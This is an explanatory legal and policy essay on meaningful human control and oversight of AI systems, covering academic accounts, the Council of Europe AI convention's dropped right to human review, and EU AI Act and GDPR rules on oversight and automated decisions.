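Baum and Laux argue that oversight is a corrective role. An overseer must be systematically prepared for the job and able to reduce the system's risks substantially by monitoring it and intervening. Being a required step in the process does not by itself give someone that ability. One person can be both a required step and an overseer, but people whose approval keeps the work moving are partly supervising themselves, so Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation.

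Some corrective involvement happens in advance. No driver can override a car's automatic emergency braking in the moment, but someone can set its sensitivity, inspect how it performs and adjust it again. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory, and think it may still work for AI agents that act too fast or on too large a scale for people to follow. A setting that nobody can revisit does not count as corrective involvement, because it is part of the design.

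### Three test cases

A clerk in a benefits office might approve a computer's recommendation every five seconds, or 720 an hour. The clerk's involvement is constitutive, because no recommendation takes effect without a click. But nobody can read a case file in five seconds, so the clerk lacks epistemic access and is not an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense. Under the tracking and tracing conditions, the system may still be under meaningful human control if the software responds to everything that the benefit rules make relevant and a senior official understands it and answers for it. The clerk contributes nothing to that control, and will not catch the fault if the software is faulty. Speed alone does not settle whether the clerk is overseeing the system, since five seconds may be enough if someone has already removed all the difficult cases. An inspector could find out by inserting some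 plainly wrong recommendations and seeing whether the clerk refuses any.

Suppose an operator has a stop button for an AI system that runs a chemical plant, and a screen that shows only the word "running". The operator has causal power, self-control and good intentions, but no way of knowing when to press the button. Sterz and colleagues' account correctly classes this oversight as ineffective. The tracing condition might still be met if the operator learned in training what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it, but the operator wouldn't know the current pressure in the tank. A pressure gauge and a rule about when to stop would largely solve the problem, and neither requires anyone to understand the network. This remedy fails for systems whose errors give no outward sign until the harm is done. For those systems, people would have to set limits beforehand or find warning signs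 inside the system.

The accounts disagree most about a system that reliably does what its designers intended with nobody watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept it as being under meaningful human control, as long as the designers' reasons are the relevant ones and at least one person meets the tracing condition. For Sterz and colleagues, the system lacks effective oversight because nobody oversees it. Baum and Laux's answer depends on whether someone still inspects the system and can revise its limits. Article 36 (*Key elements of meaningful human control*, 2016) would reject such a system if it went from one attack to the next, because the laws of war require people to judge each attack. The group adds that in equally complex surroundings, a weapon becomes less predictable the longer it operates alone and the larger the area it covers.

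A treaty's choice between "control" and "oversight" could therefore matter, because a duty of human control might permit an unattended system that a duty of human oversight would forbid. There is also a practical reason to have someone attend the system. If parliament changes the benefit rules, software that still does exactly what its designers intended will no longer respond to the right reasons, and a person needs to notice this.

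### Blame without control

Much of this debate grew out of a worry about responsibility. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People usually hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person could foresee what it would do. If the machine keeps learning while in use, neither of them can, so blaming them seems unfair, but there is nobody else to blame. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, the programmers can say they built it to make its own choices, the commander can say nobody could have predicted this one, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since someone must be able to answer for deaths in war.

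A legislature could close part of the gap by making the owner pay for any damage, regardless of fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that this kind of liability requires only simple causal control. Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge or intention as well, and they warn that courts may find it hard to convict people who had neither. They want tracing to identify who is to blame and also to ensure that some people are able and motivated to prevent the harm.

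The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they could not control. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that it had been commanded to close. The operators thought it was closed and cut back the emergency cooling water. Much of the blame fell on them, although they had plenty of controls but misleading information about when to use them.

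In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These impressions match the conditions philosophers set for responsibility, although how responsible people feel does not determine how responsible they are. The results suggest that an organisation cannot make people feel in charge just by giving them the job title.

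### Whether the term is too vague for law

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, observes that one state could take the phrase to mean that a human must approve every action, another that a human can veto actions, and a third only that humans did the original programming. Defining the phrase tends to shift the disagreement to the words in the definition. For example, if control requires "informed" decisions, "sufficient" information and "proper" training, states can argue about what those words mean.

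In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the law lecturer Masoud Zamani argues that meaningful human control is not yet a clear and enforceable standard. States told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that humans must retain, among other things, sufficient information about a weapon and the ability to deactivate it. Zamani objects that such lists mix general legal duties with technical specifications and do not distinguish well between types of weapon. For example, some munitions choose a target after launch and cannot return, though it is fairly easy to establish who launched them.

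Defenders reply that law often relies on terms like this. In 1856 an English court had to decide whether a water company was negligent after an exceptional frost damaged one of its fire plugs and a house flooded. The court asked what a reasonable person would have done, and found for the company. Judges have since applied the same test to drivers and many others, and their decisions have given the word "reasonable" much of its meaning. Crootof points out that weapons law already contains imprecise standards, such as the ban on weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". She adds that states often find it easier to agree on a broad principle first and argue about its meaning later. Article 36 notes that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. Sterz and colleagues say they kept their own definition vague on purpose, because a factory robot and admissions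 software need different kinds of oversight.

This reply is stronger for EU law than for a weapons treaty. "Reasonable" became usable because judges decided many cases and could enforce their rulings, and courts can do the same for the oversight duties in EU law. Few disputes about an autonomous weapon would reach an international court, so a vague clause in a weapons treaty could stay vague for decades. Such a treaty therefore needs stated minimum conditions more than EU law does. Crootof proposes that states must not interpret "meaningful human control" in a way that undermines existing protections for civilians. Without that limit, a state might insist on a human decision even where it would put more civilians at risk.

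### Humanwashing

A standard can also fail because people meet it in name only. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when writers and companies use phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible. They trace the term "loop" to robotics, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. Software that scores loan applications usually has no such loop, and readers cannot tell from the phrase what the person does.

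The harm can go beyond misleading advertising. Wilson and colleagues cite the scholar Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the results. Some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation may have a reason to add a person even if that person changes nothing. The comparison with "reasonable" does not answer this objection, because an organisation can more easily claim to meet a vaguer duty.

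Sterz and colleagues think it is better to define effective oversight than to give up on it. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to study who the people "in the loop" are, what they can see and how often they override the system. The override rate is informative only alongside other evidence. If overseers accept a million outputs in a row, the system may be excellent or nobody may be checking. Planting a few errors would help to distinguish between the two.

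## The Council of Europe convention and the oversight duty left out of it

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union, that works to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In 2024 it adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Early drafts gave people a right to have a human review decisions that an AI system had made or strongly influenced. The final text omits this right and does not mention human oversight, although the official commentary does. It is therefore unclear whether the convention requires states to provide human oversight.

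### What the convention requires

Articles 7, 8, 15 and 16 of the convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius have the most to do with human control. Article 7 obliges each state to respect human dignity and individual autonomy at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", adapted to the context and the risks. Article 15 entitles people to effective procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of their human rights. It also requires states to try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 16 requires states to identify, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems throughout their life, to mandate testing before first use where appropriate, and to consider whether some uses need a ban.

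Suppose a city uses an AI system to rank applicants for social housing. Under Article 14, on remedies, a rejected applicant must be able to complain to a competent authority and to get enough information to contest the decision. But no article requires a person to look at the ranking before the city acts on it, or to reconsider it afterwards.

The duties leave states much freedom. A state may "adopt or maintain" measures, so it can rely on laws it already has. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the commentary that the negotiators prepared alongside the treaty, adds that guidance and other non-binding measures can count, and that each state decides whether a system's impact is significant enough for Article 15 to apply. This freedom was deliberate. According to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preparatory committee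 had weighed a detailed convention against a framework convention, which sets out broad principles. The arguments for a framework were that detailed duties might be premature, that more states would join and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

### Whom it binds

The convention binds states, and through them public authorities and the companies that act for those authorities. If the city hires a firm to run the housing software, the city's state must still apply the convention in full. For other private companies, a state only has to "address risks and impacts". It must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. One state could regulate a bank's loan software by law while another relies on a code of practice. Stoyanova notes that Norway chose to apply the principles.

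States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international law. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. National defence is entirely outside the convention, so it does not regulate autonomous weapons. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption covers much of what AI companies do before they release a model.

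The convention was still not in force in mid-June 2026, although some websites say it entered into force in November 2025. At that time, the Council of Europe's Treaty Office, which keeps the official record, listed 21 signatories. One of them, the European Union, had ratified on 15 May, but the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification cannot count towards the three required from member states.

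### Oversight by institutions

The negotiators' examples of "oversight" in Article 8 are mostly institutional: audits, certification, ethical guidelines, data protection authorities, human rights bodies and public consultations. They mention human oversight once in this part of the commentary, and only encourage states to provide it. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, warns against taking the word to mean that a person supervises the machine.

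The French version of Article 8 uses the word *contrôle*, which often means checking or inspection, as in *contrôle technique*, the periodic roadworthiness test for cars. The French wording therefore may not require more than the English. A state could probably satisfy Article 8 in the housing case by having an agency audit the software every year, even if no official ever examined an individual ranking.

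Article 26 contains the convention's firmest oversight duty, which is also institutional. Each state must have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources needed to oversee compliance with the convention.

### How the right to human review disappeared

The preparatory committee's feasibility study of December 2020 listed "sufficient human control and oversight" among principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. A year later, the committee recommended a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system had made or informed.

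The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), which the chair of the negotiating committee proposed in June 2022, went further by also covering private companies. People would have had a right to human review when an AI system made or substantially informed a decision affecting their rights or interests, and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine. National law would have governed how people exercised these rights and could have restricted them for reasons such as public safety. The draft also required training for public bodies that used AI, including in the systems' limitations, which would have been a duty to provide some functional understanding.

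According to Amoroso, both rights survived in a revised draft that the Council of Europe (2023) produced in January. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in July, dropped the right to review but kept the option of dealing with a human. An asterisk beside the relevant article marks it as a proposal by the chair and the secretariat that the committee had not yet discussed. The proposal followed a first round of negotiations, but the draft gives no reason for the change.

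By December that option had gone too. The article on safeguards in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) merely began by "recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]", which did not oblige states to provide either. Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. Amoroso describes the whole mention as bracketed, but the brackets enclose only "oversight", which suggests that "human review" was then the less disputed term.

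Negotiators removed even this phrase in the final round. In March 2024 the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit right to human review, and in April the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked for Article 15 to mention that right. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, adopted the text in May without that reference.

### Who opposed it

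Suspicion has fallen mainly on the United States, which took part in the negotiations as an observer. Amoroso, citing a 2024 article by the news site Euractiv, writes that it "reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decision-making". Critics saw the weaker text as a concession to win signatures from countries outside Europe. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel later signed.

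The records that could confirm this are not public. The drafting group met in private, and when Stoyanova asked for the states' positions in 2025, the committee's secretariat replied that they were not publicly accessible. She concludes that the influence of individual states is hard to document.

Some early comments did leak. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention* (2022) includes a submission from Japan, which listed 16 provisions as "too ambitious" and doubted that they were feasible. The list included the right to human review and the option of dealing with a human. The compilation contains no American submission, so Japan's objection is better documented than the American one. However, it dates from 18 months before the negotiators finished the text, and it does not show that Japan caused the deletion.

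CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, an analysis by an AI policy group, cites another Euractiv article reporting that the American delegation opposed publishing the first draft. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch, which published the leaked papers, observed in *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* that the British comments did not ask for the treaty to cover private companies, and that this seemed to match the American view. These accounts make it plausible that the United States wanted a weaker treaty, but they do not show what it said about human review.

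### What the Explanatory Report adds

The deleted duty reappears as a recommendation in paragraph 103 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report. When an AI system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, effective safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight", with a person reviewing the decision before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. The overseers should have "the necessary competence, training and authority". A recital of the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words.

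None of this requires anyone to understand how a network produces its outputs. Engineers can build a limit outside an opaque system, like the insulin pump's maximum dose, and inspectors can check it. It is harder to establish that a system will always respond to its operator, because tests show only how it has behaved so far. The paragraph covers part of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs, since authority gives causal power and training helps with epistemic access. But it does not mention time, fatigue or motivation, so an official with full authority and excellent training could still have only five seconds per case.

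Paragraphs 60 to 62, on transparency, distinguish explainability from interpretability. Explainability is the capacity to give people understandable explanations of why a system produced a result, for instance by listing the factors it used. Interpretability includes making the system's internal workings understandable, which is close to mechanistic understanding. The negotiators accepted that this is often impossible, noting that even designers may not have ready access to the precise path to an outcome. They made the degree of transparency depend on circumstances and the state of the art. States may also balance transparency against trade secrets and national security.

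More could be expected of states as interpretability research advances, without an amendment to the treaty, because it refers to the state of the art. But a developer can also cite technical limits to excuse a system that is more opaque than it needs to be. Rudin showed that, for bail and credit decisions, a simpler model that people can read may work equally well. States could close this gap by asking developers why they chose an opaque model.

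### Why the report does not settle the matter

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs how much weight the Explanatory Report has. Under Article 31, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes related documents that all the parties have agreed on or accepted. Under Article 32, interpreters may use other material, such as earlier drafts, to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity.

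Amoroso concludes that the convention's explanatory report is better treated as supplementary material under Article 32 than as context. Government experts prepared the report and no state is known to have objected, which could support treating it as context. But it opens with a disclaimer, also in the version that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, that it is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation". Amoroso contrasts this with the 2018 protocol on data protection, whose explanatory report counts as context because the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed it. Interpreters can still use the AI report because the phrase "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" is vague.

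Even if the report were fully authoritative, its wording would not create a duty. "Should" expresses a recommendation, and "for instance" presents human oversight as one example of a safeguard. Earlier drafts are also supplementary material, and they show that the negotiators removed a right to human review. A government could argue that a court should not read back into Article 15 what the states took out. A claimant could answer that the states removed one means of protecting people but kept the duty to protect them effectively. The deletion is consistent with both explanations, and it is hard to choose between them without the negotiating records.

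### Deriving the duty from human rights law

Amoroso accepts that the convention does not expressly require human oversight, but argues that human rights law does. He relies on positive obligations, which are duties to protect people from harm, not merely to refrain from harming them. The European Court of Human Rights applied such a duty after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby homes and killed 39 people in 1993. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier, and the court held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act.

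The argument has four premises:

1. States must take effective general measures to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights.
2. AI systems that make or substantially inform decisions about people create such risks, because they make errors that even their developers cannot always predict or explain.
3. Human involvement reduces these risks.
4. Nothing else can replace it.

If all four are true, a state that allows such systems without human oversight violates its existing obligations. Amoroso adds that Article 16 of the AI convention, which requires states to address adverse impacts adequately, would then require oversight too. This is consistent with the Explanatory Report's statement that the convention creates no new human rights obligations, because the duty would come from older law. The duty would also bind every state party to the European Convention on Human Rights, whether or not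 it ratifies the AI convention.

Established case law supports the first premise. The second is plausible for software that decides benefit or asylum claims, though the risk varies greatly between systems. The argument therefore depends mainly on the last two premises.

### Does human involvement reduce the risk?

Amoroso defends the third premise by arguing that people and machines fail differently. He argues that AI systems detect statistical patterns without grasping what they mean, so a person can notice mistakes that the system cannot. Whether AI systems grasp meaning is disputed, but the premise does not depend on it, because an overseer can be useful as long as the overseer and the system do not make the same mistakes.

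But different mistakes are not enough to make review beneficial, because an overseer can also overturn decisions that were right. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the overseer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

so review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and an overseer catches 40% of the errors. That leaves 30. If the overseer also overturns 1% of the 950 correct decisions, the total is about 40, and review has helped. At 3%, the total is about 59, and review has made things worse.

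It is harder for an overseer to improve a more accurate system. If the system's error rate is 5%, this overseer reduces total errors only if they overturn less than about 2.1% of the correct decisions. At an error rate of 1%, the limit falls to about 0.4%. How real overseers perform is an empirical question, and Amoroso cites evidence that time pressure, deference to superiors and fear of blame discourage people from overriding a machine. He therefore attaches conditions: overseers need the power to intervene while the system is in use, a functional understanding of the system and its known failures, interfaces that support intervention, and an employer that rewards scrutiny.

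The premise is more convincing for the zero draft's right to ask for a review than for routine approval of every output. A person who asks for a review usually has a reason to think the decision was wrong, so the reviewed cases are more likely to contain errors. People who received what they wanted seldom complain, so most correct decisions in their favour are not at risk of being overturned. But people who do not know that something went wrong will not ask for a review.

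### Is it irreplaceable?

Amoroso supports the fourth premise by saying that automated processes cannot replicate the distinctive features of human judgement, and are unlikely to in the foreseeable future. Technical safeguards alone, such as an AI system that checks itself, therefore cannot replace it.

Some risks are better controlled by measures other than human review of each decision. An auditor who compares outcomes can find that software refuses housing to women twice as often as to men with the same needs, which an official reviewing one refused application cannot see. A fixed limit on insulin doses is more dependable than a nurse who has to notice every excessive dose. A state can also require a simpler model or ban a use.

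The European Court generally lets states choose how to meet their positive obligations. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides, it said that a state that fails to take one measure may still fulfil its duty by other means. It still found a violation, because the authorities had neither maintained the defences nor warned the residents. Paragraph 38 of the Explanatory Report similarly leaves the choice of means to states, as long as the result conforms to their human rights obligations. A claimant arguing that human oversight is mandatory would therefore have to show that the state's other measures were not enough.

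That is easiest when a case depends on something the system was never built to consider. If an applicant missed a housing appointment because of an emergency operation, a model that receives only the word "absent" will treat the applicant like everyone else who failed to appear. An audit of averages may never reveal the mistake. A person who can hear the explanation and change the decision would correct it, although a newer AI system might too. Amoroso limits the claim to the present, and since the argument is about reducing risk, the duty would weaken if machines became better reviewers than people. Vredenburgh and Lazar's arguments that people are owed reasons and that someone must answer for the use of power might give the duty a more lasting basis, as might the reference to human dignity in Article 7. But these arguments would need their own support in the case law.

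Amoroso's argument therefore establishes a narrower duty than a general requirement of human oversight. States must deal effectively with the risks of AI decisions, and they must provide human review where only that would be effective.

### Stoyanova's reading

Stoyanova agrees that the negotiations lowered the level of protection, partly because the final text regulates private companies only indirectly. She does not think its abstract wording necessarily makes the obligations weak, since states must apply it consistently with human rights law. She also argues that the convention imposes positive obligations on states to regulate companies, including by preventing harm.

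She gives the Explanatory Report slightly more weight than Amoroso does. She accepts that it is supplementary material, but thinks interpreters can also treat it as part of the treaty's context, which would let them consult paragraph 103 without first finding Article 15 ambiguous. This changes little in practice, because Amoroso already considers Article 15 vague enough to justify consulting the report, and "should" remains a recommendation either way.

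Amoroso uses human rights law to find a duty that the AI convention does not state. Stoyanova expects the two to influence each other, with the AI convention's principles, including transparency and oversight, also helping courts to develop human rights law. The European Court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a trade union case, it took account of provisions of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted.

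The Court could do something similar if a person challenged an automated refusal of housing or benefits. It could draw on Articles 8 and 15 of the AI convention, even if the state had never ratified it, and decide whether that person should have had access to a human reviewer. It could also decide whether a reviewer who had only the system's score was an effective safeguard, a question the negotiators left open.

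## European Union law and the duty to design for oversight

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, a duty that negotiators left out of the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign that oversight to competent people. Older EU data protection law gives people rights against decisions that a machine makes alone.

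These laws are not treaties, but they bind 27 states, and the EU's decision to sign the AI convention provides that the EU will implement it exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. Treaty drafters could also copy the laws' wording. *The International Community's Need for Human Oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a post from the international law journal MJIL Online, proposes a treaty on human oversight of AI in employment, education and law enforcement. The post predates the Act's adoption, but it recommends Article 14(4) of the draft as a model because it sets out clearly what an overseer must be able to do.

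### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, covers uses such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and asylum. The second, based on Annex I, covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, mainly where a failure could injure someone.

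Article 14 begins with a general duty to build the system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

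Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a company uses software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The recruiter who oversees it must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, such as unreliable scores for people with career breaks, and to notice when it behaves oddly. The recruiter must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and to interpret the output correctly, which might mean knowing that a score of 70 is not a 70% chance of doing the job well.

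The recruiter must be free to disregard, override or reverse a score, or not to use the software in a particular case. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". For hiring software, a safe state may just mean that applications wait until a person reads them. A ventilator that simply stopped could kill the patient, so its safe state might be a fixed breathing rhythm that does not depend on AI.

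None of this requires the recruiter to know how a network turns a CV into a score. Knowing a system's capacities and limitations is functional understanding. The requirement to interpret the output comes closest to mechanistic understanding, but it refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", so it does not require tools that do not yet exist. The Commission's draft, which MJIL Online quotes, would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. Legislators lowered the standard in the final text to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", but both versions concern what a system can and cannot do.

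Article 14 could still keep some opaque systems off the market, because a developer cannot tell a recruiter about limitations it has never looked for. This is a particular problem when a company adapts a general-purpose system to hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to address part of this problem. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must pass on "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing, but it can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that the system is not to become a high-risk one.

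Like the AI convention's explanatory report, paragraph 4 leaves out time, fatigue and motivation. A recruiter who has to read 2,000 applications by Friday could make little use of even an excellent interface.

### Providers and deployers

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must meet Article 14 by building oversight measures into the system, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. With hiring software, for example, the software company must give the recruiter a way to override a score, and the employer must allow the recruiter to use it. According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, the deployer's oversight tasks also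 include ensuring that input data are relevant and representative, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

Article 14 is much like a duty of result, but the required result is a property of the system's design. Article 26 is closer to a duty of conduct. A provider and a deployer could both comply and the overseer could still miss a serious error. Each could blame the other, since the provider might say that the deployer had too few staff, and the deployer might say that it followed the provider's instructions.

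The Omnibus left the wording of both articles unchanged but changed some related rules. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to support its development but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent. The Commission may also limit how Article 14 applies to products such as medical devices, where other EU law protects people at least as well.

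The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions that these requirements must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the new machinery rules need not oblige employers to assign a competent overseer to a factory robot. Employers would still have duties under workplace safety law.

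### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these people have a constitutive role because the deployer needs their approval to act, whereas the rest of Article 14 mainly concerns people who can correct the system.

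A second reviewer adds more when the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But if one false match in ten is a lookalike who would fool anyone, reviewers with the same individual error rate would both confirm about 11%, even if their other errors were independent. The figure would be higher still if the second reviewer could see the first one's answer and tended to agree with it.

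The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. It does not apply in these fields if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Decisions made solely by machine

Data protection law has dealt with automated decisions for much longer. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing judgements of people's behaviour on automated personality profiles, and the EU adopted a broader rule in 1995. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision is based on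 a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

As Baum and Laux note, many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a person in the chain of decision. The AI Act instead requires that someone be able to change what the system does. An organisation might take a decision outside Article 22 by adding a clerk who approves every score, but this does not help under the AI Act unless the clerk can effectively oversee the system.

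Article 9 of the modernised Convention 108, a treaty, contains a right similar to the GDPR's. It protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It does not state that a human must consider those views, though it seems to imply this. A law can create exceptions if it includes suitable safeguards.

Article 9 also entitles people to know, on request, the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them. Unlike the first right, this one also applies when a human takes part in the decision. In the explanatory report's example of credit scoring, a person should learn the logic that led to a "yes" or "no" and not just the answer. States outside Europe can join, and Argentina and Uruguay have ratified the 2018 protocol that contains these rights. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to enter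 into force and was still several short in mid-2025.

### When a score counts as the decision

In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

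If the Court had accepted this, the applicant could not have required either company to explain the score, because the bank that made the decision was unable to explain it and SCHUFA, which could, had not made a decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

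Whether a decision counts as human therefore depends on how much the score determines the outcome, even if a bank employee signs it. This test partly addresses the problem of reviewers who see only a score. The Court did not set a threshold, however, and a high rate of agreement with the score would not be enough to show that a decision was automated. A regulator would also need to know what else the employee looked at and whether they could have decided differently.

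### What explanation a person is owed

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In 2025 the Court interpreted this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the agency's automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk.

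According to the Court, people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Giving them a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people would learn nothing from it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

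A company can give this kind of explanation without mechanistic understanding. It can raise the customer's stated income by €200 a month, run the model again and report whether the answer changes. This also avoids a weakness in explanations from a second, simpler model, which, as Rudin points out, can disagree with the original. Such an explanation could then describe principles that were not the ones "actually applied".

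However, such explanations can be true and still leave out the best ground for a complaint. A customer who learns that a higher income would have helped can correct a wrong figure or wait for a pay rise. But if the model also penalised the customer's postcode, the customer will find out only if the company tests a different postcode, which it may prefer not to do.

A company that cites trade secrets to avoid explaining must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. This lets an expert examine details that would mean little to the customer.

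Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to explanation to many decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. An employer covered by this article would have to explain a rejection even if a recruiter had made the final choice.

### The new timetable

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union's stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments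 mostly bought time.

Many systems will be exempt for longer than these dates suggest. If a provider lawfully puts hiring software on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it unless its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout, so for the next year it will be the more important protection for most people who face automated decisions.

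### The draft standard for human oversight

Harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that does so can presume it complies with the requirements they cover. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

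DIN, the German standards body, published a draft of the standard for human oversight in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October. The draft distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. It also covers reaction times, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. The contents list also includes ways to keep reviewers of biometric matches independent, which the two-person rule needs to work well.

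The standard will help deployers less than providers. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the same draft, describes it as primarily intended for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Employers can already use national advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote as practical guidance until the standards are ready.

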